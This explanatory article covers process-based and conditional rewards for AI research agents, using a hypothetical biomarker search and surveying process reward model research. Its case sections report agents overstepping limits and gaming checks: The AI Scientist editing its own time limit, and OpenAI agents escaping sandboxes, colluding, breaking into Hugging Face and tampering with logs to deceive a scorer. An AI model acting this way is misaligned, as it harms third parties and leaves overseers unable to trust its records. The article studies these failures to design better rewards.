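# Rewarding an AI Research System Only When Its Work Follows Ethical Guidelines: How Process-Based Rewards Are Built and How They Fail

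## Why the way an AI system does research matters for its reward

A research agent is an AI system that carries out research in many steps, from choosing data to writing and running analyses to writing up the results. Most current ones consist of a large language model and software that lets the model search the literature, execute code and read the output. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes "agentic scientific systems", which plan and execute such computational workflows, from full "AI Scientists", which also revise their hypotheses based on the experiments they run. The difference matters little for training, because both make a long series of choices before any result appears.

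Developers can improve a research agent by scoring its work and training it to score higher. The simplest thing to score is the result. A developer can also make the score depend on how the agent reached it, and reward the agent only if its work followed stated ethical and methodological rules.

### How a reward changes a research agent

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour, describes reinforcement learning as repeated trial and error in which an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing the next action. For a research agent, an action might be a database query, a few lines of code or a paragraph of the write-up. A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task, including all its actions, observations and outputs. When the attempt ends, a program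 or a person gives it a reward. The training program then updates the model, adjusting its internal values so that the actions in well-rewarded trajectories become more likely and those in badly rewarded ones less likely.

In group-relative training, the policy attempts the same task several times. The training program then reinforces the attempts whose rewards are above the group's average and makes those below it less likely.

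If the reward depends only on the final result, a good result reinforces every step the agent took to reach it, including both careful steps and steps that broke rules. Over many attempts, the effects on irrelevant steps tend to cancel out, because those steps appear in failures as often as in successes. But a rule-breaking step that makes success more likely appears more often in successes, so training reinforces it overall.

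An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward depends on the steps, whatever the result. A conditional reward rewards the result only if the agent's process passes a compliance check, in which a program, model or person decides whether the trajectory followed the guidelines. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that rewrites parts of its own software. Its system similarly checks each rewrite before grading it, and rejects any that changes even one byte of a protected file. A program can compare files exactly, but it is much harder to establish whether a patient consented to a particular use of her records or whether a write-up left something out.

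Outcome rewards can encourage reward hacking, the usual name for earning a high training score in a way the designers did not intend. In an example from Dharna and colleagues, a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter may hide things in the wrong cabinets.

### A search for a marker, under five rules

Suppose a hospital group gives a research agent the records of patients who took a certain drug, and asks it to find a marker of treatment response, for instance a blood protein whose level predicts who will benefit. The agent works under five rules:

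1. Use only data with valid consent.
2. Fix the analysis plan before seeing outcomes.
3. Correct for multiple tests.
4. Report every analysis run.
5. Stay within authorised systems.

Suppose also that the agent earns an outcome reward whenever it reports a marker with a statistically significant link to response, at the usual 5% level. A protein with no real link to response still has a 5% chance of appearing to have one. Each of the five rules now keeps the agent from earning some of its reward.

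The consent rule limits how many patients a study can include. A study with a 50% chance of detecting a real marker has roughly a 79% chance if the number of patients doubles. An agent that adds records from people who never agreed, or who agreed to something else, will therefore find more markers, many of them real.

Fixing the plan in advance also stops an agent from looking at the outcomes and then choosing whichever analysis gives a positive result. There may be four reasonable definitions of "response" and three reasonable cut-offs for a high protein level, which makes twelve possible analyses of a single protein. If the twelve were independent, each with a 5% false-positive rate, a protein unrelated to response would pass at least one of them 46% of the time. They overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

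Testing many proteins has the same effect on a larger scale. If an agent tests 100 independent, worthless candidates without correcting for the number of tests, the chance that at least one clears the 5% threshold is over 99%. The standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which brings the chance of any false discovery back to about 5%.

The reporting rule lets readers notice when the correction is missing. If the write-up mentions one analysis and leaves out the other ninety-nine, readers see a single respectable result and cannot know that it needed correcting.

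An agent could gain from breaking the last rule. Another hospital's server may hold data on more patients, and the evaluation server may hold the data the hospital group plans to use to verify the marker. An agent that reaches the evaluation data can pick the protein that will pass verification.

In a group of eight attempts, seven might follow the rules and find nothing, while one tests everything, reports the best result and receives the reward. Only that attempt scores above the group's average, so training reinforces it.

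A better outcome reward would catch part of this. If the agent earned its reward only when the marker held up in new patients, it would no longer be rewarded for most of the false discoveries that come from flexible plans and uncorrected tests. But the consent rule is outcome-neutral, meaning that a breach does not make the result wrong, so an outcome reward cannot detect a breach, however demanding the replication. A real marker will replicate even if the agent found it in records it had no right to use or on another hospital's server.

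### The AI Scientist and its time limit

In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented The AI Scientist, a system that takes a broad direction in machine learning research, generates an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, and writes and reviews the paper, for about $15 a paper. Alongside its successes, its developers published a list of "bloopers" and said the system occasionally tried to improve its chances of success by modifying the script that ran it. When the experiments in one run hit the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. The accompanying paper, *The AI Scientist* (2024), also describes a run in which the system wrote code that kept relaunching itself until a person had to step in, and another in which it filled nearly a terabyte of storage. The developers recommended strict isolation for anyone running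 the system.

This is modest evidence, because Sakana AI built the system on existing models such as GPT-4o and did not train them on a reward for finished papers. The episode therefore cannot show that a reward taught the behaviour. It is also unclear how firm the limit was. The relaunching code was in the experiment file, which the system was supposed to edit, and if the time limit was there too, "workaround" is a fairer word than "breach". The episode still shows that a system with a goal and a constraint it could edit did edit the constraint, at least sometimes.

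Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe the same system in a later paper, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. They submitted three of the system's manuscripts to a conference workshop with a 70% acceptance rate, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. They also built an Automated Reviewer, which a developer might use as an outcome reward. Its overall accuracy was close to that of human reviewers, but it accepted about half of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected. In an earlier consistency experiment, human reviewers accepted 17% of rejected papers. A more discerning reviewer would help screen out weak papers but would do little to detect an analysis that the manuscript never mentions.

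### The break-in at Hugging Face

The second case is far more serious and involves models that had undergone heavy reinforcement learning. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. An agent proves success on a task by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. The tests ran in isolated environments, without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products. Starting on July 8, agents got past the isolation and reached the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

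The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The trouble usually began with agents given impossible tasks. By OpenAI's count, no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned in the messages were among those 198.

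METR concluded that the agents' main motive for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could get past a check they expected it to make. They already had the answers, because within hours of making contact, and days before the attack, they had found a way to produce a valid flag for any task. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented this check. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the investigators as saying that nearly all of the agents' effort went into convincing the scorer that the flags were legitimate, including a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions.

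OpenAI's report gives a different motive, that the agents were looking for solutions online, which is closer to the company's first statement of July 21. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* traces how the story changed. The accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, since Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, names learning about the scorer as the most common reason for joining but also lists the search for particular solutions. METR had a large set of about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, but it relied heavily on AI agents to read them and says these readers were often unreliable.

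METR's version is more uncomfortable for anyone who hopes to reward good process. The agents expected a check on how they had obtained the flag, and they responded by shifting their effort from faking the answer to faking the record. The evaluation used impossible tasks and very large budgets, and OpenAI calls it an outlier, so we can't infer from it how often a process check will have that effect.

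OpenAI's retrospective on the training of these models gives more direct evidence about outcome rewards. One agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It got access anyway, copied the original into its submission and received a positive reward, and training then reinforced the behaviour. Another had to give a post a particular timestamp, found that its interface had no such function, and gained control of the underlying machine to do it, which also earned a reward. The rate of such out-of-bounds probing rose over one of the training runs behind the main model. Measures other than reward can also reduce this kind of behaviour. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the software and standing instructions that surround its public products cut the tendency to compromise outside systems on this benchmark more than a hundredfold.

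### Whether a correct result excuses the route

Under a conditional reward, the agent that took records without consent earns nothing, even though the marker it found is real. A drug company might reasonably ask why a true and useful finding should count as a failure.

The way an AI system does research matters partly because of what science is for. Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment* that science requires a chain of inference from evidence to claim, because other people need that chain to criticise, replicate and build on the work. They write that a system that makes its predictions through an opaque process fails this norm "even when accurate". Their argument covers the reporting rule and the analysis plan quite well, but it does not really cover consent, since an agent could fully document its theft of data. Consent matters because patients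 whose data is used without it have the same complaint whether or not the marker is real.

In training, though, the most important reason is that the reward changes the policy, which is then used on the next dataset. A human supervisor can accept a lucky result and still reprimand the person who cut corners to get it. An outcome reward cannot separate the two, so it makes corner-cutting more likely next time, when the marker may be false or the server may belong to someone else. Such cases do occur, and researchers have measured how often correct answers come from invalid shortcuts.

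Dharna and colleagues describe a case from fusion research in which everyone agreed that the method mattered. A controller trained by reinforcement learning kept the plasma in a reactor stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. It used coils that served another purpose, and this put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the control strategy was new but asked the team never to use it again. The team retrained the controller without those coils, and it controlled the plasma without the strain, so the restriction had little downside once someone had thought to state it.

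Following the guidelines will sometimes make an agent much less likely to succeed. In the marker search, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real protein marker at the ordinary threshold has only about a 25% chance after the standard correction for 100 tests. Leaving out the patients without valid consent lowers the odds further. The agent would miss most real markers of that strength. This would be a compliant failure, an attempt that followed every guideline but did not reach the desired result.

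Rewarding only approved methods may also discourage invention. Dharna and colleagues stress that the same search process produces both exploits and discoveries, and that the difficulty is aligning models without making them less creative. *The AI Scientist* reports some unexpected benefits from the lack of guardrails, alongside the runaway processes. OpenAI concedes that developers often want a capable agent to find hidden efficiencies and shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate wanted shortcuts from unwanted ones in training. The best-known example of such invention is a move by the program AlphaGo that surprised professional Go players in 2016. The move went against what every student of the game learns, and a reward for approved technique would probably have trained it away.

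But that move was legal in Go and only broke a convention. The distinction between rules and conventions carries over fairly well to the marker search. None of the five rules specifies which proteins the agent should consider or which statistical model it should try, and four of them barely limit its choice of method. The exception is the rule that the agent must fix its plan in advance, because many discoveries begin when somebody notices a pattern they were not looking for. Human researchers usually report such a pattern as exploratory and test it again on fresh data. A compliance check that could not distinguish an honestly labelled exploration from a quietly rewritten plan would penalize both.

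## What process supervision is and what experiments have shown

Process supervision means training a model with feedback on its intermediate steps. It usually relies on a process reward model (PRM), a second model that scores the first model's steps. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) distinguish outcome rewards, given once at the end of the trajectory, from step-level rewards, given at the end of each step. A compliance check also has to judge how an agent worked, but most of what researchers know about scoring work step by step comes from mathematics.

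Nearly all existing process reward models (PRMs) score whether a step is correct or leads to the right answer. Applying an ethical guideline requires judging whether the step is allowed, and this difference limits how much of the method can be reused.

### How developers make a process reward model

Developers first decide what counts as a step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their solution-writing model to start each step on a new line, which suits mathematics. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys finer and coarser divisions, such as scoring every token (a word or part of one) or merging neighbouring steps. A research agent's work is already divided into separate actions, such as queries and code runs, but these vary greatly in size. One script could select the patients, test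 the proteins and delete the failed results, and a single score for it would not distinguish between those three decisions.

People or programs then label the steps in a collection of sample attempts, in the simplest case with 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. The PRM, usually itself a language model, learns to predict the label from the task and the work so far. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

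$$L = -\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \,\right],$$

where $y_i$ is the label of step $i$ and $r_i$ is the PRM's score for it, between 0 and 1. For a good step, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive. Some newer PRMs write a critique before they give a score, which takes longer but gives people something to read.

To compare whole attempts, developers have to turn the step scores into one score. Suppose two attempts at the marker search each have three steps (choosing the patients, testing the proteins and writing up), and the PRM scores them like this:

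| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product | Minimum | Last step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Attempt B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Attempt A has one doubtful step, and attempt B has three fair ones. Multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest ranks B higher, using only the last step's score ranks A higher, and averaging the scores gives a tie.

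If each score is the probability that its step is correct given the earlier ones, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole attempt is correct. But the product penalises length. Two hundred steps at 0.99 each give 0.13, which is a problem for a research agent that takes many steps. The minimum avoids this, and one bad step still gives the whole attempt a low score. Using only the last step's score makes sense only if each label covers all the work so far, because then the final score reflects earlier mistakes. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) uses the proportion of correct steps, so one bad step in a hundred lowers the reward by 1%. In mathematics the choice may matter little. Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of their test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

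During reinforcement learning, the training program can also reward the model step by step. The usual method values a step by adding up the rewards from that point on. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that this also adds up the process reward model's errors, and that a policy can exploit steps with wrongly high scores. A method called PURE uses the lowest reward instead of the sum, so every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score, and later steps contribute nothing.

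### The first comparisons in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback using a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In the most outcome-based method, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. The simplest process-based method trained the model to imitate complete human solutions.

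They also trained two reward models to choose among solutions. The outcome reward model (ORM) learned to predict whether the final answer would be right. For the process reward model (PRM), annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave every step a label for whether the work up to that point was correct.

The team measured both final-answer error and trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contained at least one mistake. For instance, one model wrote that there are two days in a day but still reached the correct number of face masks.

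| Training, and how the final solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only; majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation; majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only; ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation; ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation; PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the ORM; ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the PRM; PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

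Training on right answers alone produced nearly as many right answers as imitation did, but many more of them rested on bad reasoning. The process reward model (PRM) had no clear lead over the outcome reward model (ORM). The ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising valid steps is easier for a model than working out the answer, and that the ORM therefore learned to check steps even though it was trained only on final answers. The trace error rates are noisy, and the best model's ranges from 0% if both raters had to object to 6.8% if only one did.

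Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, returned to the question with a stronger model based on GPT-4, a harder set of problems called MATH, and far more labels. Their labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral and, in nearly all of the data, stopped at the first negative one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. For each of 500 test problems, a fixed model called the generator wrote 1,860 solutions. A process reward model (PRM) and an outcome reward model (ORM) each picked one, and a program checked its final answer. The PRM's picks were right 78.2% of the time and the ORM's 72.4%. Choosing the generator's most common answer was right 69.6% of the time.

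The team kept the generator fixed and deliberately did not train it with reinforcement learning, so the result concerns ranking finished solutions and gives no direct evidence about a policy that learns to earn high step scores. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), blurs this distinction slightly by describing a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". OpenAI also presents process supervision as both safer and more accurate, but acknowledges that nobody knew how far the results would hold outside mathematics.

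The ORM and the PRM were trained on different data, so the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore used the large PRM to label the same solutions for smaller reward models, and the models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. They think scale also explains why Uesato's team found little difference in final answers. In Lightman's data, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, and more step labels worked better.

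### Step scores without human labels

Human labels are expensive, so most later work tries to do without them. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". The method estimates this by having a model, called the completer, finish the solution several times from that step. The step's soft label is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

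Hard labels can mark a poor step as good because a single successful continuation is enough. If a poor step leaves a 10% chance of success, four continuations will include at least one success 34% of the time, and eight will do so 57% of the time. The team found the same tendency when they labelled 160 steps by hand. Hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time with four continuations, and less often with more.

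Wang's team used their PRM for reinforcement learning. Step rewards raised the accuracy of a small model, Mistral-7B, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, compared with 81.8% when it was trained with an ORM. On MATH, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% with the ORM. After this training, the PRM was less useful for choosing among the model's answers. On MATH, picking the most common answer now gave 42.3% accuracy, while picking the answer the PRM scored highest gave 41.1%. Wang and colleagues think the PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model.

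Another approach needs no continuations. Researchers train a language model $\pi_\phi$ as the scorer and compare it with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward for step $i$ is

$$r_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(\text{step}_i \mid \text{task, earlier steps})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{step}_i \mid \text{task, earlier steps})},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. If the scorer finds a step three times as likely as the reference model does, the step earns about $1.1\beta$. The rewards for all the steps add up to a score for the whole attempt, and training fits only this total, so that it is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The step rewards come out as a by-product. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) tests the idea on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, and reports that adding real step labels brought no further improvement.

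PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) applies this during reinforcement learning. It derives step rewards from the outcomes of the policy's own attempts and combines them with the outcome reward. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only where the outcome is either success or failure. It adapts the idea to agents by training the scorer on pairs of trajectories for the same task, so that the better trajectory gets the higher total score.

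*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a loop that collects an agent's attempts, trains a process reward model (PRM) on them and updates the agent's policy to raise the PRM's scores. Each update keeps the policy close to the previous one, because the PRM was trained only on the previous policy's attempts and is less accurate on attempts that differ from them.

The newest methods still derive process supervision from outcomes. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) train a model to write out its reasoning about a solution, then label each step, then give a verdict on the answer. The model earns a reward only if the verdict is right, on the theory that careful step checks lead to better verdicts. They also warn that step labels based on continuations may not match whether the step itself is correct. The model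 completing the solution may recover from a wrong step or fail after a correct one.

### Whether outcomes alone are enough

If step rewards can come from outcomes, perhaps nobody needs to label steps at all. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a version of this. They assume that every step has a true reward and that the outcome is the sum of those rewards over the $H$ steps of an attempt. Under process supervision the learner sees each step's reward, and under outcome supervision only the total. From totals, the learner can still search for the step-reward function that best fits the recorded outcomes by least squares, and use it to fill in the missing rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the resulting error for any policy $\pi$ satisfies

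$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected total and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its expected total under the fitted rewards. The data contain $n$ attempts, and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage measure $C(\pi)$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ reaches some situation and takes some action there more often than the policy that produced the data.

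The bound shrinks as the data grow, and it rises only polynomially with the number of steps. If attempts become twice as long and coverage stays the same, it takes eight times as much data to keep the bound unchanged. Theorists had expected a much worse result because outcome supervision seemed to need coverage of whole trajectories. A policy that makes a certain action twice as likely at each of ten steps can make the full sequence 1,024 times as likely, while the ratio at any single step may be only two. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors, and that any gap seen in experiments probably comes from the training algorithms.

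The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the data cover what the new policy will do. The coverage assumption is problematic for language models. Pan and colleagues define a language model's state as the prompt plus everything written so far. Under that definition, the last state and action identify the whole trajectory, so covering states and actions is as hard as covering trajectories. The comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, but the bound may be too large to be useful for either.

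Jia's team also prove a result for learners that can try out continuations, as Math-Shepherd does. A policy's Q-function gives the expected outcome after a step, and its advantage function measures how much the step changed the expected outcome. The advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward, whereas a Q-function can lead to a worse policy.

For example, suppose the chance of success starts at 50%, rises to 70% after the first step, falls to 40% after the second, and the third step succeeds. The advantages are +0.2, −0.3 and +0.6, which sum to +0.5, the outcome (1) minus the starting chance (0.5). The values in between cancel exactly here, and they cancel on average when the environment is random. Every attempt at a task starts with the same chance of success, so total advantage ranks attempts in the same order as the outcome does. By contrast, the Q-values of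 0.7, 0.4 and 1.0 sum to 2.1, and this total depends on the route and grows if the model takes extra steps while its chance of success is high.

An advantage-based process reward may speed up learning, but it leads to the same best policy as the outcome reward, so it cannot add a preference that the outcome reward lacks.

Experimental results are more mixed than the theorem suggests. In their survey, Liu and colleagues find that process reward models (PRMs) are often better than outcome reward models at choosing or searching for solutions, provided that reliable step scores exist. In reinforcement learning the advantage is less clear, because outcome rewards sometimes work better and noisy step scores can lead to reward hacking. *VeriGate* (2026) also argues that a PRM, as a learned model, can be biased or miscalibrated, whereas a trustworthy program that checks final answers is hard to fool.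 Still, favourable results for PRMs continue to appear, including those for data-analysis agents in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026).

### Helpful steps and permitted steps

Liu's team distinguish two kinds of step label. Value-based labels, as in Math-Shepherd, estimate how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, while correctness-based labels, as in PRM800K, record whether the step itself is right. The two overlap heavily in mathematics because a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. Even human labels mix them. Uesato's annotators could mark a step as a major mistake because it made the correct solution unreachable, and Lightman's labellers called a step positive only if it also made progress towards the solution.

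An ethical condition requires that the agent be permitted to take the step, and in research a forbidden step can be both correct and helpful. Uesato and colleagues warned that, outside mathematics, undesirable behaviour may improve the outcome, as when a system manipulates its users into reporting more satisfaction. They therefore expected outcome rewards to improve the process less in other domains than they had in arithmetic.

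Suppose the agent in the marker search earns its reward only if it finds a real marker that holds up in new patients. As before, adding records without consent doubles the number of patients and raises the agent's chance of success from 50% to 79%. Math-Shepherd's soft label would be about 0.50 for using only records with consent and about 0.79 for adding those without it. The hard label with eight continuations would almost always be 1 for both.

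The other methods have the same problem. If the policy adds the forbidden records in half of its attempts, its average chance of success is 64.5%, so the violation has an advantage of +14.5 percentage points and following the rule has an advantage of −14.5. About 61% of successful attempts would contain the violation, compared with 30% of failed ones, so a PRIME-style scorer that learns to tell successes from failures would learn to associate the violation with success.

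Some required steps would score badly. In the earlier example of correcting for 100 tests, if replication removes the false positives without penalizing the agent, the label would be near 0.25 for making the correction and near 0.80 for skipping it. Reporting every analysis would neither raise nor lower the score, because the write-up does not affect whether the marker replicates.

Step rewards of this kind could well be worse than a plain outcome reward, because the policy should learn sooner to commit a violation that helps it succeed. With an outcome reward, training needs many attempts to separate the violation from the harmless steps around it, whereas a good success-based PRM rewards the violation directly.

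Correctness labels do not identify ethical violations, since a query that retrieves patient records without consent can be flawless code. Labellers need to judge whether each step follows the ethical guidelines, which requires more information, such as each patient's consent status. They also need to keep labelling after the first mistake. Stopping there is reasonable in mathematics when everything after the mistake is worthless, but an agent that misuses data at step 3 may also hide an analysis at step 40. Some violations are omissions, such as a missing correction, and a labeller who goes through the steps one at a time has no step to mark for them.

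The theorem looks more useful when the total is a count of violations. A reviewer could read each trajectory and report only how many steps broke a rule. Because that number is a sum over steps, a learner could, under Jia's assumptions, use many such totals to work out which kinds of step break rules. Success scores contain no such information about consent, however many the learner has.

A few process rewards already judge steps by written criteria instead of by whether they lead to eventual success. *FaithMed* (2026), which trains language models for evidence-based medical reasoning, has a judge score each step against the parts of a rubric that apply at that point. The training program then compares the step with others in similar situations and rewards the ones that satisfy the rubric better. This comparison has a drawback for ethical rules because, if every attempt in a group uses the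 same forbidden records, they all score equally badly and none falls below the average.

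## Turning ethical guidelines into conditions that can be checked

Research guidelines are written for trained people to interpret, but a compliance check has to produce a definite result for each attempt. Before a developer can attach a reward to a guideline, somebody has to turn it into a condition that the agent's work either meets or doesn't. How hard this is depends mostly on what the checker would need to know.

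### Sorting the demands

The Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964 and last revised in 2024, sets out principles for medical research on people. The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity covers every discipline, and ALLEA, the federation of European academies, published the current edition in 2023. US federal rules define research misconduct much more narrowly, as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The requirements in all three can be sorted by what a check would have to establish.

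| What the check must establish | Examples |
|---|---|
| The agent took no forbidden action | Making up data or results (US definition); using identifiable patient data without consent (Helsinki) |
| A required action came earlier | An ethics committee approves the study before it begins; researchers register it before recruiting anyone (Helsinki) |
| Some fact holds for the whole project | No omitted results distort the research record (US definition); negative results become public (Helsinki); authors disclose their use of AI tools (European Code) |
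| Somebody judges the conduct acceptable | The study's importance outweighs the risks to participants (Helsinki); researchers design their work with care (European Code) |

Suppose an attempt consists of the actions $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_T$. A ban specifies a set $F$ of forbidden actions, and the agent complies if no $a_t$ is in $F$. A rule about order requires one type of action to come before any action of another type. For example, the agent may have to file a plan before it opens any outcome data. Many rules about a whole project compare two sets after the work is over. If $R$ is the set of analyses the agent ran and $W$ is the set it reported, full reporting means $R \subseteq W$. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether a study's importance outweighs its risks.

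The sorting also determines when software can intervene. A program can block a forbidden action, and it can withhold the outcome data until a plan exists. It can confirm an omission only after the agent has finished, because the agent might still add the missing analysis in the last paragraph of the write-up.

Under the US rules, honest error is not misconduct, and a finding of misconduct requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. It is unclear how a checker would establish any of these for a language model. The model's written reasoning might help, although using it in training creates other problems. A developer could drop the requirement, since the reward exists to change behaviour and not to assign blame. The agent would then lose its reward because of accidents too, which may be acceptable for a breach of patient privacy but seems harsh for a mistyped file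 name.

### What each rule of the marker search needs

The ban on unauthorised systems is the easiest of the five rules to check. The checker needs a list of permitted systems and a network log, and a firewall can enforce the same list. The developer still has to decide whether a blocked connection attempt counts as a violation.

A rule requiring valid consent is harder to check than a similar ban on opening certain records. The checker has to get each patient's consent status from the hospital, and somebody must judge whether the consent is valid for the study. A patient may have agreed to "research on heart disease", for example, which may or may not cover a drug company's search for a marker. The Declaration of Helsinki also allows research without consent in exceptional cases, if obtaining consent would be impossible or impracticable and an ethics committee approves. The same query can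 therefore be legitimate or not, depending on an approval that exists outside the agent's work.

The rule about the analysis plan concerns order, so a checker can test much of it with two reliable timestamps. The checker also has to establish that the plan was specific and that the agent kept to it. A plan that names neither the definition of response nor the cut-off would still let the agent choose any of the twelve analyses described earlier.

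Correcting for multiple tests and reporting every analysis both require the full list $R$. Suppose the agent tests 100 proteins that have no real effect, using several scripts, and the checker counts only the ten tests in the last script. The checker would accept a threshold of 0.005, but the standard correction for 100 tests is 0.0005. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false discovery is then 39%.

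The list may have to extend beyond a single attempt. *AdaPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-science agent that makes five attempts at each task and keeps its notes, models and results between attempts, which improved its scores considerably. In the marker search, an agent with such a memory could test 100 proteins in its first attempt and only the most promising one in its second. The record of the second attempt alone would show a single test, so no correction for multiple testing would appear necessary.

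### Code that inspects the work

A program can read the agent's files, the variables in memory and the system logs, and return a pass, a fail or a score. It returns the same result for the same evidence and takes little enough computation to run after every action. But it tests only what its writer thought of, usually by looking for a visible sign that the guideline was followed.

The most detailed example for research agents is *SciencePRM* (Ma, 2026), a Stanford course project from June 2026. It has six checks, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, for agents that analyse gene-activity data. These data are counts of RNA molecules in cells or tissue samples. Some samples yield more molecules than others for technical reasons, so analysts usually rescale, or normalise, the counts before comparing samples.

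| Check | What earns a zero |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | The agent starts statistical work that needs normalised data without having any |
| Raw counts | It runs a parametric test, one that assumes a particular distribution, when it has only raw counts |
| Choice of test | The test doesn't suit the current form of the data |
| Multiple testing | The agent ran tests and never corrected for their number |
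| Leakage | It fits a data transformation to the whole dataset before setting test data aside |
| Grounding of claims | Numbers or names in the final answer match nothing the agent computed |

After each piece of code runs, the program examines the variables in memory, including their type, size and range of values, so the check does not rely on the agent's description. Ma also closed some obvious loopholes. A tiny throwaway table does not count as normalised data, and the agent gets credit for a correction only if it calls a recognised correction routine, not just for having the word "adjust" in the code. The leakage check remained close to a stub.

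The raw-count check shows how much such code depends on its setting. DESeq2, a standard program for finding differences in gene activity, fits a parametric model to raw counts and normalises them itself. Read literally, the check would penalise an agent for using DESeq2 correctly. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) lists the opposite mistake in its review of an older benchmark called BixBench, where a reference answer was produced by running DESeq2 on already normalised data. The check suits Ma's tasks, where the prompt fixes the type of test, but a developer who reused it elsewhere could train an agent to avoid good practice.

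### A judge with a written rubric

When there is no simple sign to check for, a language model can act as a judge, reading the record and scoring it against written criteria. It usually gives a score for each criterion or step, with a short explanation. The judge can recognise a vague plan or a misleading sentence, which few programs can do. But RAND warns that language models used this way can be biased, lack robustness and agree poorly with experts, particularly in specialised scientific fields.

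What a judge can check depends largely on whether it can run code. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* describes DataPRM, a process reward model (PRM) with 4 billion parameters that scores each step of a data-analysis agent. Its developers had found that existing PRMs miss "silent errors", in which code runs without crashing but gives a wrong result. In one case, an agent said it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a deforestation map. The program reported that it had saved the image, and the PRM marked the step correct, but the zone was missing from the map. DataPRM can open the files and run its own code before it scores a step.

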